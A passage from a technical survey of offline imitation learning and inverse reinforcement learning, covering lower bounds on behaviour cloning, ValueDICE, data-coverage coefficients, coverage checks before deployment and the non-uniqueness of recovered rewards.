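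### Comparing whole distributions of returns

All the methods so far assign a single reward to each state-action pair. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) treats the reward as random and learns its distribution. The distribution matters when the expert is cautious. Two routes may both take 30 minutes on average, but a driver who must catch a train will avoid the one that occasionally takes an hour.

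Their method, DistIRL, asks for more than a higher average return for the expert. The expert's return should be at least as likely as the policy's to exceed any given threshold, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. If F_E(z) and F_π(z) are the probabilities that the two returns are at most z, the reward should minimise

∫ max(F_E(z) − F_π(z), 0) dz

which adds up the violations across all thresholds. The policy step then maximises a measure that emphasises bad outcomes, by default the average of the worst 5% of returns.

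Wu and colleagues tested DistIRL on simulated robots with rare, large penalties for risky movement, using ten demonstrations from a risk-averse expert. On Hopper it scored 886, compared with 892 for the expert, 346 for cloning and 260 for ValueDICE. On HalfCheetah it scored 3,469, compared with 2,828 for cloning. They also applied it to recordings of freely moving mice, where the average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with measured dopamine levels.

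Comparing returns still requires an estimate of how the policy behaves. DistIRL makes this estimate by taking states from the demonstrations and actions from the policy. This is the half-corrected substitute for on-policy data described earlier, which leaves out what happens after a mistake. On the toy road, with a reward of 1 for each step that stays on the road, this method estimates the swerving policy's average reward as 0.99, when the true average is about 0.50.

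## The fourth view: without extra data, nothing offline beats cloning

The methods in the last three sections all try to learn a better policy from the data than behaviour cloning would. According to the fourth view, none of them can do so reliably when the data consist only of expert demonstrations. Demonstrations do not show what the expert would do in states outside the data, or where the actions the expert avoided would have led, and a new objective cannot add that information. The claim is about the policy's worst-case performance. It does not apply to learners that also have data from other behaviour, and it leaves open whether a learned reward is useful for something else.

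### A lower bound for every offline learner

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, proved the central result. Take a task with |S| states that lasts H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and give the learner N expert trajectories. Whatever algorithm the learner uses, there is an environment and a deterministic expert for which its expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at least a constant times

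min(H, |S|H²/N)

The proof uses an environment with a cliff. If the agent takes the expert's action, it stays safe and its next state is drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Any other action drops the agent off the cliff, where it earns nothing for the rest of the task. One safe state is common and the others are rare, with probability 1/(N + 1) each. At any given step, a rare state has about a 37% chance of being absent from all N demonstrations. If the agent lands in a state that is absent at that step, it has to guess the expert's action.

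Suppose there are 100 rare states, two actions and 10,000 demonstrations. At each step, a safe agent has a 0.0037 probability of being in an unrecorded state, where it has to guess and is wrong half the time. It loses about 9 of the expert's 100 points over 100 steps and about 33 of 200 over 200 steps, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

Cloning achieves this limit up to a constant. With a deterministic expert, it copies the right action in every recorded state, so it can go wrong only in unrecorded ones. On average, the expert spends at most about |S|/N of its time in unrecorded states, and substituting this fraction into Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound gives |S|H²/N. For experts that randomise, Rajaraman and colleagues prove the same bound with an extra factor of log N.

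There is also a discounted version, which Li and colleagues quote in their study of ValueDICE. The learner receives m independent state-action pairs from dE, and the gap is at least of order

min(1/(1 − γ), |S|/((1 − γ)² m))

Cloning again matches this up to logarithmic factors. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) likewise gives an example in which cloning's loss grows with the square of a discounted task's effective length, 1/(1 − γ).

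These results are compatible with Foster and colleagues' proof that cloning's loss can grow linearly. Rajaraman and colleagues allow the expert a different policy at every step, so seeing its action in a state at step 5 doesn't help predict the right action in that state at step 6. If the expert uses one policy throughout, a trajectory supplies about H useful examples for each decision instead of one. The discounted bound is stated in terms of m, the number of single state-action pairs. N trajectories of effective length 1/(1 − γ) give m = N/(1 − γ), so the bound becomes |S|/((1 − γ)N), which is linear in the effective length. Foster and colleagues also show, for a related setting, that querying the expert during training improves the worst case by at most a logarithmic factor.

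### Why ValueDICE leads back to cloning

ValueDICE seemed to contradict the bound, because it beat cloning on several tasks with a single trajectory and no other data. Li and colleagues examined its objective to find out why. They began with γ = 0, where it reduces to

max_π min_ν { ln E[exp ν(s, a)] − E[ν(s, ã)] }

Both averages are over the recorded states, since ValueDICE's training treats each one as a possible starting state. The action a is the recorded one, and ã comes from the policy. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, the inner minimum is minus the average KL divergence of the policy's action probabilities from the recorded action frequencies. It reaches its highest value, zero, when the policy matches those frequencies, as the cloned policy does. The policy's behavior in other states doesn't affect this value, so the cloned policy is one of many optimal policies.

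Li and colleagues expected the same for larger γ but found it hard to prove. They turned to a simpler form of occupancy matching, which minimises

Σ_t Σ_{s,a} |dπ_t(s, a) − d̂_t(s, a)|

where dπ_t is the policy's distribution at step t and d̂_t is the recorded one. For a finite problem with one trajectory from a deterministic expert, and a policy that acts uniformly at random in unrecorded states, their theorem states that cloning is the only optimum.

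The theorem holds when transitions are deterministic, because cloning then replays the recorded trajectory and achieves a distance of zero, while any other choice in a recorded state immediately creates a mismatch. The theorem as stated also covers random transitions, but there it can fail. Suppose the expert's action leads from A to B with probability 0.1 and otherwise to C, the expert reached B in the recording, and no action leads out of B or C. Another action always leads from A to B. Over the three steps after the first, cloning accumulates a distance of 5.4. Taking the other action adds 2 at the first step and nothing afterwards. The proof does not cover this case because it includes each action's effect on only one later step.

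But an offline learner could not exploit the exception, because the demonstration doesn't show where the other action leads. Li and colleagues' broader argument therefore still holds. ValueDICE's offline objective evaluates the policy only in states the expert visited, so on the toy road it gives no information about what to do in the ditch. Li and colleagues conjecture that other adversarial methods also reduce to cloning offline.

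### A better-tuned clone

If both methods have the same solution, something else must explain ValueDICE's lead. Li and colleagues reproduced the comparison and noticed that the clone did well early in training and then got worse, a sign of overfitting. They added weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the network's parameters. Trained on one trajectory, the clone then nearly matched the expert and performed as well as ValueDICE.

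ValueDICE uses orthogonal regularisation to reduce overfitting, which pushes the rows of each weight matrix towards being perpendicular. It performed poorly without this regularisation. The version with γ = 0, which ignores the consequences of actions, still beat the clone without weight decay. This suggests that ValueDICE's advantage doesn't come from matching the expert's occupancy over time.

Kostrikov and colleagues had also regularised their clone, but it predicted both a mean action and a variance from the same hidden layers. Li and colleagues found that this design performed very badly, and instead used a clone that outputs a single action and minimises squared error. So the original result depended on the design of the baseline as well as on regularisation. The same doubt applies to other comparisons in which a clone fails with one trajectory, including SoftDICE's.

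#### What happens when most of the trajectory is missing

The original tests gave ValueDICE complete trajectories. Li and colleagues also ran tests with ten trajectories, keeping only one in every 20 transitions and this time allowing interaction with the environment. Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) still learned the tasks, but ValueDICE failed.

Both methods are designed to match the expert's occupancy, so Li and colleagues blame the optimisation. DAC computes its value targets with a slowly updated copy of the value network, which helps keep the estimates from diverging, and ValueDICE has no such copy. With complete trajectories it does not seem to need one, because it behaves like cloning, and cloning has no value estimates to diverge. This also casts doubt on ValueDICE's apparent efficiency online. On many tasks it needed only about 50,000 environment steps, compared with 3 million for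 GAIL, but its learning curves looked much the same with no interaction.

### Why MuJoCo hides compounding error

Cloning can match the expert from one trajectory in MuJoCo, despite the quadratic bound, because transitions there are almost deterministic and starting states lie in a small range. With deterministic transitions, a clone that starts in a recorded state and copies the expert's actions stays on the recorded trajectory to the end. It can go wrong only if the starting state is new. For m complete trajectories from a deterministic expert, Li and colleagues bound cloning's gap at order |S|H/m when transitions are deterministic, compared with |S|H²/m in general.

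Suppose chance determines only the starting state in the cliff example, and each start leads along its own fixed path. With 10,000 demonstrations, the clone then loses about 0.4 points over 100 steps and 0.7 over 200, instead of 9 and 33. In MuJoCo's walking tasks, a fall ends the reward, as it does at the cliff, but a well-trained clone rarely encounters a new situation.

Dropping transitions from the demonstrations makes the problem hard again, because the clone then passes through states missing from its data. Ho and Ermon subsampled their demonstrations this way in the GAIL experiments, which partly explains why cloning scored very low on Hopper. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers distinguish complete from subsampled trajectories, and test on tasks with random transitions and varied starting states.

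#### Continuous actions complicate the explanation

The counting argument treats each state as either recorded or new. When actions are continuous, such as the torque at a joint, a clone never reproduces the expert's action exactly, so it is always slightly off the recorded path. How far it drifts depends on how it responds to being off the path. If its response makes the deviation 10% larger at each step, a deviation of 0.001 grows to almost 14 after 100 steps.

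*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that exponential growth of this kind can be unavoidable for smooth, deterministic policies, even if the expert and the environment are also smooth and deterministic and small disturbances die out by themselves. In the proof, the demonstrations are consistent with two environments, and any policy that imitates the expert closely enough to do well on the demonstrations makes at least one of them unstable.

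The result covers every algorithm that learns from expert data alone, including offline reinforcement learning and offline IRL. This supports the fourth view's pessimism about new objectives, but also shows that "cloning" is too broad a category. Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors grew less when the policy committed to four or eight actions at a time, or was a diffusion model that generates actions. In the same test, applying no control gave larger errors at first, but eventually gave smaller errors than every learned policy. They also prove that ordinary cloning works when the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough. But if the environment itself may be unstable, no type of policy avoids exponential error in the worst case.

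### The argument from moment matching

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, reach a similar conclusion about offline methods without counting states. A moment, in their sense, is the average of some function over a policy's behaviour. As with Abbeel and Ng's features, matching the expert's average for every function in a class that contains the true reward guarantees the expert's score. The guarantee for an imperfect match depends on which functions the learner compares, and on whose states:

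| What the learner matches | What it needs besides demonstrations | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, over its own trajectories | Runs of its policy | εH |
| Values of actions, in the expert's states | Nothing | εH² |
| Values of actions, in its own states | Runs of its policy and answers from the expert | εRH |

Here ε is the remaining mismatch per step, after rescaling the functions to a common range, and R is the most total reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. GAIL belongs in the top row and DAgger in the bottom row. Cloning and ValueDICE belong in the middle row, along with SPOIL, which uses the same performance-difference lemma.

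The cliff example shows why the first two rows differ. Suppose H = 100 and the learner steps off at the start with probability p. In its own trajectories, it spends a fraction p of its time at the bottom, so the reward mismatch is about p at every step. A mismatch of 0.001 therefore means p = 0.001 and a loss of 0.1 points. In the expert's states, the error appears only at the first step, so averaging over 100 steps reduces the mismatch to about p/100. A mismatch of 0.001 then allows p = 0.1 and a loss of 10 points.

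This argument holds even with unlimited demonstrations, because ε can come from imperfect training or a restricted policy class. It shows that cloning and ValueDICE have the same kind of guarantee. Li and colleagues consider finite data and show that the two methods can have the same solution. AdVIL, Swamy and colleagues' own method for matching values offline, performed about as well as ValueDICE and cloning on most tasks in their experiments.

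### Energy-based imitation and its critics

Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020), in *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*, tried to improve on cloning with demonstrations alone. They argued that cloning wastes the information in how often the expert visits each state. Their method, EDM, trains a network that gives every action a score f(s, a), and uses the scores twice:

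π(a | s) = exp f(s, a) / Σ_b exp f(s, b)

p(s) = Σ_b exp f(s, b) / Z

The first formula is the policy, and the second is meant to model the policy's distribution of states, with Z making the probabilities add up to 1. Training raises both ln π(a | s) and ln p(s) on the demonstrations. The gradient of ln Z requires samples from p. EDM produces them by starting from random states and repeatedly moving them in small steps towards higher probability while adding noise. Jarrett and colleagues reported consistent gains over earlier offline methods on control and healthcare tasks.

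Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues object in *A Critique of Strictly Batch Imitation Learning* that p may be unrelated to the states the policy would visit. The formula for p doesn't include the transition probabilities. Adding any function g(s) to all the scores in a state leaves the policy unchanged but can turn p into almost any distribution. For example, if an environment always starts in the same state and no action leaves it, every policy spends all its time there, yet p could be uniform over all states.

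They also show that the extra term can pull a perfect clone away from the expert. Their example has two states with two actions each, and a single parameter θ sets the policy in both. The first action always has a score of zero, and the second has a score of θ in state 1 and θ/2 in state 2. The expert has θ = 1. At that value the gradient of the cloning term is zero, but the gradient of ln p is about 0.17 in state 1 and −0.25 in state 2. These average to zero over the expert's states only if the expert spends about 42% of its time in state 2. Otherwise EDM moves away from the correct policy, even with unlimited demonstrations.

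In response, Jarrett and colleagues published a blog post acknowledging the notation problem. The critique doesn't show that their measured gains were wrong. The extra term could act as a regulariser, much as weight decay does, but it provides no information about the learner's own state distribution.

### What the bound leaves open

The lower bound assumes that the learner has no information about transitions beyond the demonstrations. A supplementary log can provide some. In the cliff example with two actions, one logged transition from a rare state is enough to identify the expert's choice there. If the logged action leads over the cliff, the expert takes the other action. Otherwise, the expert takes the logged one.

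Rajaraman and colleagues quantify the value of such knowledge. With known transition probabilities and a deterministic expert, their algorithm copies the expert in recorded states, and elsewhere chooses actions that best reproduce the expert's state-action distribution. Its gap is at most of order

min(H√(|S|/N), |S|H^(3/2)/N)

which beats the offline limit by at least a factor of √H when N is large. They add that approximate transition probabilities also help, at the cost of a further error term.

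The gain can be larger for tasks with a cliff. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, prove that on such tasks a form of adversarial imitation with known transitions has a gap of order min(1, √(|S|/N)), regardless of the task's length. To match the expert's later states, the learner must find the earlier actions that keep it off the cliff. But in environments where no state leads to any other, matching later states doesn't help the learner choose earlier actions, and the loss grows linearly with H.

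Extra data do not automatically help. In *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) study a clone trained on the expert and supplementary data together. If a share η of the trajectories comes from the expert and the rest from a worse policy, the clone's gap to the expert can remain as large as (1 − η) times the difference between the two policies' scores, up to a constant, however much data there is. The harm comes from bad actions recorded in states the expert visits. If the worse policy never enters those states, its data do no harm in their analysis.

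The method then weights each logged pair by a discriminator's estimate of the ratio of dE to the density of the combined data. In a finite problem, a discriminator that fits the data exactly gives zero weight to every pair outside the demonstrations, so the method does no better than cloning them. It can improve on cloning only if the discriminator generalises, so that logged pairs similar to the expert's also receive weight. With one expert trajectory on four MuJoCo tasks, the method had the best average score on two kinds of log, one from a reinforcement learner's training run and one with noisy copies of expert behaviour. DemoDICE did well on only one of the two.

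*How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* selects logged actions that lead to states the expert visited. Assuming deterministic transitions, it proves error bounds for a learner when the log connects new starting states to the demonstrations.

A worst-case bound also does not show which method will do better on a particular task, as Li and colleagues acknowledge in their ValueDICE study. The learner cannot generalise between states in the cliff environment, but it usually can in real tasks. The bound is consistent with SPOIL's advantage over cloning when the environment was simple and the expert complicated.

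The bound also doesn't rule out learning a reward alongside the policy. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, describes work that applied offline IRL to fixed sets of example responses. The method produced a reward as well as a policy, and kept the model's outputs diverse while maximising task performance. Text generation has deterministic transitions, because each new word is added to the text so far, so cloning should suffer less from compounding error in this setting.

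### Choosing a policy without running it

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends cloning as the first baseline in any offline study. If a more sophisticated algorithm cannot beat it, the data may contain too little information, or the algorithm may be overfitting its value estimates. But the comparison is unfair if researchers use the environment to tune only one of the methods.

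Li and colleagues noticed the clone's overfitting by running its policy in the simulator throughout training. Someone working offline could not do this, and would not know when to stop training or how much weight decay to use. Their result shows that a well-regularised clone can match ValueDICE, but not that someone with a single trajectory and no simulator would find the right setting. The same is true of ValueDICE's regulariser and discount factor.

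Some published results depend on far more access than this. Jarboui and Perchet picked CAMERON's best policy using test runs in the real environment, which took as many as 15 million steps, five times what Li and colleagues say GAIL needs to learn online. *TROFI* and SPOIL's control experiments also reported the best of several results, which overstates performance because the scores are noisy.

The offline substitutes are weak. Measuring how well each policy predicts the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations catches ordinary overfitting. But those demonstrations cover only the expert's states, and Simchowitz and colleagues' result means that a policy with a small error there can have an exponentially larger one when it runs. Off-policy evaluation needs a reward function, and in imitation the true one is unknown. Using the learned reward instead would favour policies that exploit its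 mistakes. Until better selection methods exist, the most informative offline comparisons fix all settings in advance, give the clone the same tuning effort as the other methods, and report the final policy from each run.

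## What the logged data must cover

A log of other behaviour can help a learner do better than behavioural cloning only if it contains the transitions its method requires. Some methods need data covering every policy they try during training, while others need data covering only the expert.

### The concentrability coefficient

The usual measure of coverage is the concentrability coefficient, the largest value of the occupancy ratio at any state-action pair:

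C(π) = max dπ(s, a) / dD(s, a)

The coefficient C(π) equals 1 if π produced the log, and is infinite if π visits a state-action pair that the log does not contain. Jiang and Xie (2025) show in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that, for one standard way of estimating a policy's value, the error bound is proportional to √(C(π)/n), where n is the number of logged transitions. Doubling the coefficient therefore doubles the data needed for the same bound.

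In the two-state example, the coefficients depend heavily on who produced the log:

| Policy | Log made by coin flips | Log made by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's policy | 3.3 | 1 |
| Always stay in A | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Move to B at once and stay there | 4.0 | 191 |

No policy has a coefficient above 4.0 for the coin-flip log. The expert's log is ideal for evaluating the expert, but it contains very little data on staying in B. On the toy road, the coefficient for a log of expert driving is 1 for the expert and infinite for any policy that swerves.

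If a share η of the log comes from π, then dD is at least η dπ everywhere, so C(π) is at most 1/η. For example, if 1% of the log is expert data, the expert's coefficient is at most 100.

Theorists use three main coverage conditions, from strongest to weakest:

1. The log covers every possible policy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this kind of uniform coverage often unrealistic, because the learner has no control over how the data were collected.
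2. The log covers every policy that the learner meets during training.
3. The log covers the expert. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, build their theory on this condition, with the best policy in the role of the expert.

Even a finite coefficient for the expert can be too large to be useful. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) assumes that the logging policy has some chance of taking the expert's action in every state the expert visits. In a corridor with two actions at each step, one of which ends the trip, a policy that chooses by coin flip meets this assumption but gets through 20 steps only about once in a million attempts.

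Assumptions about the environment can weaken these requirements. Jiang and Xie show that if the errors in the value estimates are linear in known features, the log only has to cover the combinations of features that the policy produces. Data from one road could then support estimates for another if features such as speed and distance from the kerb determine the values. For learned models, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) compares the model's error on the policy's pairs with its error on logged pairs. This measure is never larger than the ordinary coefficient and can be much smaller if the model generalises well.

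### What each method needs

| Method | What the log must cover |
|---|---|
| Adversarial imitation with estimated occupancy ratios | Every policy met during training |
| Learned model without pessimism | Every policy that the model might make look good |
| Learned model with pessimism, such as MILO | The expert |
| Fixed discriminator, followed by reinforcement learning without pessimism | The expert and every policy met during training |
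| Fixed discriminator with a KL penalty, such as DemoDICE | The expert |
| Cloning the demonstrations | Nothing further, if the demonstrations follow the expert's own distribution |

Algorithms that evaluate each policy before improving it need logged data that covers every policy they meet during training. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline reinforcement learning theory, similarly notes that the function classes these algorithms use must be able to represent the value of any policy they encounter.

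Demonstrations alone rarely provide this coverage. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves that its lower bound for offline imitation does not apply if the expert explores enough to cover every policy the algorithm might return. The number of demonstrations required by SPOIL's guarantee then grows with the fourth power of the coefficient, which here compares state distributions at each step. A coefficient of 20 would multiply the requirement by 160,000 compared with a coefficient of 1.

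### Why covering the expert is not enough for the discriminator

Suppose the log contains only expert driving on the toy road, and partway through training the policy still swerves into the ditch on 1% of road steps. Updating the discriminator requires an average over the policy's own pairs, but the log contains none from the ditch, so the average is undefined even though the log covers the expert perfectly.

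Rescaling the weights to average 1 hides the problem, because every negative example is then a car staying on the road, exactly as the expert's car does. The best discriminator so trained outputs 0.5 on every recorded pair, as it would for a perfect imitator.

A KL penalty rules out any policy that visits a state-action pair outside the log, because KL(dπ‖dD) is infinite for that policy. DemoDICE therefore searches only over weightings of the logged pairs and never needs the ratio for a policy that leaves the log. The log must still contain the pairs the expert visits, or no weighting can reproduce the expert's behaviour. The penalty constrains only the weights, so the network trained to clone the weighted data may still choose actions outside the log.

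Pessimistic methods keep these policies in the search but give them low values. Coverage-stopped FORE, for example, counts only the reward that a policy earns before it first leaves the log. Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse a method that subtracts a margin from each estimated value, with larger margins for state-action pairs that appear less often. The method can be run without knowing the coefficient C. With N samples, the bound on the gap between the learned policy and the best one shrinks as √(C/N) for most mixed logs, and as 1/N when nearly all the data come from the best policy. These results assume that the log records the true rewards, so they support the policy step but not the learned reward.

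The same analysis also has a result that favours cloning. In a problem with a single state, if the best action makes up more than half of the log, the error from picking the most common action falls exponentially with N, while the pessimistic method's guarantee improves much more slowly. With two actions and a 60% share for the best one, the most common action is wrong about 3% of the time with 100 entries and less than 0.01% of the time with 400.

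### What happens when the log gets worse

*Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) varied the amount of expert behaviour in the log while keeping the demonstrations fixed. The experiments on four simulated robots used five demonstrations and a log of 1,000 random trajectories plus zero, three or five expert ones. Those on four tasks with a simulated hand used 50 demonstrations and a log of 1,000 poor trajectories plus zero, 30 or 50 expert ones.

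The ROIDA method clones logged actions that a discriminator scores highly. It also learns a value function from all the data, so that it can still learn from bad trajectories how to get back to states the expert visited. The table compares ROIDA with three other methods, including Xu and colleagues' discriminator-weighted cloning. In the Relocate task, the hand has to move a ball.

| Task and expert trajectories in the log | Cloning the demonstrations | DemoDICE | Discriminator-weighted cloning | ROIDA |
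|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, none | 67.2 | 38.6 | 72.0 | 84.6 |
| Hopper, 5 | 67.2 | 68.8 | 80.9 | 88.5 |
| Relocate, none | 33.0 | 2.3 | 35.1 | 59.7 |
| Relocate, 50 | 33.0 | 2.1 | 62.9 | 71.9 |

Averaged over the three logs, DemoDICE did worse than cloning the demonstrations on seven of the eight tasks, and ORIL did worse on all eight. Training with a poor log can therefore produce a worse policy than training on the demonstrations alone. DemoDICE's results on Hopper are what we would expect from a penalty that pulls the policy towards the log, but its failure on Relocate hardly depended on the log's quality.

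ROIDA had a higher average than cloning on every task, even when the log contained no expert trajectories. This suggests that poor data can be useful for more than finding hidden expert behaviour. But the results varied widely between runs. On Hopper with the worst log, the standard deviation was 16 for ROIDA and 37 for discriminator-weighted cloning. Despite its robustness in these tests, ROIDA still has coverage requirements, because its value function evaluates the policy's own actions, which may be missing from the log.

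Qu and colleagues tested logs with much less overlap with the expert in January 2026. They started with a million transitions from partly trained policies and added 200 expert trajectories, 30 or none. In the hardest setting, half of the million transitions came from random behaviour instead. If each expert trajectory lasts 1,000 steps, the first two logs give the expert a coefficient of at most 6 and 34. Without expert trajectories, the 1/η rule gives no limit. The average scores over four simulated robots were:

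| Expert trajectories in the log | Cloning the log | SMODICE | DILO | IOSTOM | TGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 58.5 | 72.4 | 98.4 | 108.8 | 112.4 |
| 30 | 60.0 | 64.1 | 66.7 | 96.5 | 105.6 |
| None | 59.8 | 64.7 | 62.7 | 67.4 | 81.1 |
| None, half random | 9.3 | 60.0 | 51.5 | 47.1 | 73.7 |

IOSTOM matches the distribution of state transitions without first training a discriminator. It still performed well with 30 expert trajectories in the log, except on HalfCheetah, where its score fell from 92.2 to 53.4. With no expert trajectories in the log, SMODICE, DILO and IOSTOM did only slightly better than behavior cloning on the log, so they gained little from the demonstration.

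TGE's distance-based reward degraded more slowly, but TGE also ended far below the expert's average of 109.5, and most of its score on the medium log came from its underlying offline algorithm. Distances help a learner choose among the behaviours in the log, but they do not add expert actions that the log lacks.

### Demonstrations with the wrong mix of states

Demonstrations can also have a coverage problem. If a camera records some junctions more often than others, the recorded states no longer follow dE, even though the actions are still the expert's. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) shows how this undermines the guarantee for behavioral cloning.

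In their example, a mistake in the first step leads to mistakes in all the later ones. Suppose the task has 100 steps worth one point each, and the imitator gets the first step wrong 10% of the time, so it loses 10 points on average. The starting state should make up 1% of the data, but suppose it makes up only 0.01%. Ross and Bagnell's upper bound on the loss, calculated from the error on these data, would then be 0.1 points. That is too low by a factor of 100, which is the expert's concentrability coefficient.

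Their method, DrilDICE, reweights the demonstrations before cloning them. It solves

min_π max_d { E_d[ℓπ(s)] − α D(d‖dD) }

where ℓπ(s) is the policy's error in state s, D is a divergence, and d has to satisfy the flow equation. The policy therefore trains on an unfavourable distribution of states, but one that stays close to the data and that some policy could produce. The solution resembles DemoDICE's, with the policy's error in place of the reward. The learner alternates between computing weights and cloning with them.

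In an exact solution, the flow equation alone would determine the weights. With a deterministic expert, the data contain a single action for each state, and dE is the only distribution over those state-action pairs that satisfies the flow equation. The weights would therefore be dE/dD whether the learner looked for the worst distribution or the best one.

The results in a small gridworld with four rooms come close to this. When Seo, Lee and colleagues raised one room's share of the data from 8.9% to 40%, cloning scored 88.5, worst-case weighting 95.0 and best-case weighting 94.2. The two kinds of weighting gave very different results on simulated robots, where neural networks satisfy the flow equation only approximately. On Hopper, with the data split equally between states near to and far from a reference point, DrilDICE, the worst-case method, scored 67.1, cloning 35.4 and best-case weighting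 8.6. DrilDICE had the highest average in 17 of 18 settings that changed the mix of states or actions.

DrilDICE did worse when the data contained few early steps from each trajectory. On HalfCheetah, it scored 77.1 with mostly early steps and 5.7 with mostly late ones, while behavior cloning scored 72.7 and 2.4. Switching to another divergence also lowered DrilDICE's score on Walker2d from 52.6 to 14.4 when the steps came mostly from the middle of trajectories.

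Seo, Lee and colleagues also added complete trajectories to the robot data, and at least one example of every state to the gridworld data. The experiments therefore show that reweighting can correct a skewed sample, but they do not test it on data with whole regions missing.

### Checking coverage before deployment

A learner can partly check whether the log covers the expert's behavior by looking for demonstrated state-action pairs that have no close match in the log. This check finds gaps only in situations that the demonstrations include.

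Checking a learned policy is harder. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) proposes running the policy in a learned model and using a classifier to estimate the policy's occupancy ratio w at each logged pair. The effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which is small if a few pairs account for most of the total weight. Steier's rule of thumb is to deploy only if the effective sample size is at least 200 at every step, 99% of the weights are no higher than 30, and the log passes a similar check on its features.

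In Steier's illustrative gridworld, a log of 5,000 random episodes fails the test with an effective sample size of 74. Adding 200 episodes from a slightly randomised version of the learned policy raises the effective sample size to 312. The 1/η rule explains why so few episodes help. They make up 3.8% of the new log, so if they came from the learned policy itself, no ratio could exceed 26. But collecting them requires access to the environment, so a strictly offline learner could only decide not to deploy the policy.

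The test can also miss a serious failure. On the toy road with an expert-only log, the swerving policy's true ratio is about 0.5 at every logged pair, because the policy spends the rest of its time at pairs outside the log. The weights are all equal, so the effective sample size equals the size of the log and the policy passes. However, the weights average 0.5 when they should average 1. Van der Laan and Kallus use this missing mass to diagnose poor coverage. A learner can therefore often detect that a policy will leave the log, but not what will happen afterwards.

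Some theoretical work avoids the problem by assumption. For example, *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) assumes that the learner knows an upper limit on the coefficient. Rashidinejad and colleagues' method does not need this limit, but a user still needs the coefficient to know how strong the guarantee is. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) proves for a related problem that a learner with zero error on the available data can still make errors after deployment if new cases fall outside those data.

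Steier lists rigorous confidence intervals for coverage with function approximation as an open problem. For now, failing a coverage check is a good reason not to deploy a policy, but passing is much weaker evidence that the policy is safe to run.

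## Whether the recovered reward is the expert's reward

Coverage limits how good a policy a learner can get from a log. Someone who wants only that policy doesn't need to know whether the recovered reward is the expert's. But a reward that will be reused after a road closes or a hospital changes its equipment has to lead to suitable behaviour under the new conditions as well as reproduce the old behaviour.

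### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Finding some reward that fits an expert is trivial, since a reward of zero always does. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, restate a result of Ng and Russell as a formula that generates all the rewards under which the expert is optimal in every state. With discounting, it reads

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − A(s, a)

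V can be any function of the state. A is zero for the expert's actions and any non-negative number for the others. A sets the penalty for each mistake, and an expert who never makes mistakes gives no evidence about how large those penalties are.

A noisy expert reveals more. In the maximum-entropy model, the frequency of each action shows how much worse it is than the alternatives, so ln πE(a | s) takes the place of −A and only V remains free. Writing Φ for −V gives

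r(s, a) = ln πE(a | s) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

The terms in Φ are called potential-based shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding them to a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Along a trajectory, the γΦ(s′) added at one step cancels the Φ subtracted at the next, leaving only −Φ at the starting state, which the policy cannot affect.

In the two-state example, the expert stays with probability 0.95 in A and 0.1 in B. Every reward in the table makes this behaviour optimal when the usual bonus for randomness is included. The second row uses Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10, and the last two rows use values of Φ that give one action zero reward in both states.

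| Reward | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | Chance of trying to move when A is locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln πE | −0.05 | −3.00 | −2.30 | −0.11 | 5% |
| Shaped with Φ(B) = 10 | −0.05 | 6.00 | −3.30 | −10.11 | 99.8% |
| Staying earns 0 | 0 | −23.21 | 0 | 22.46 | about 0% |
| Moving earns 0 | 1.58 | 0 | −0.83 | 0 | 17% |

The last column describes a changed environment in which a locked door keeps the agent in A whichever action it takes. The choice of action then depends only on the immediate rewards, and the four reward functions lead to very different behaviour. Under the second, the agent tries to move almost constantly, because its reward for moving includes 9 points for arriving in B, which it still collects when the door stops it. If the reward took the next state as an input, the agent would not receive those points, and the shaping would stay harmless as long as γ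 did not change as well.

### What each method leaves behind

GAIL's reward is useful only for training its own policy, because it approaches a constant as that policy approaches the expert and then cannot guide a new policy elsewhere. AIRL's reward remains usable after training.

The reward ln(dE/dD), which compares the expert's data with the logged data, does not fade in this way, but it mixes the expert's preferences with the habits of whoever produced the logged data. It makes the expert optimal only when combined with the KL penalty for departing from the logged data, so the objective is incomplete if that data is discarded.

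| Method | Reward at the end of training | What else shapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, ValueDICE, SPOIL | None that is usable | Not applicable |
| GAIL | Discriminator output, constant at a perfect match | The final policy |
| ORIL, DemoDICE, SMODICE | Ratio of expert to log | Who produced the log |
| IQ-Learn | Computed from Q by the inverse Bellman operator | The dynamics and the penalty on large rewards |
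| Offline ML-IRL, CLARE | A reward network | Gaps in the log, through pessimism |
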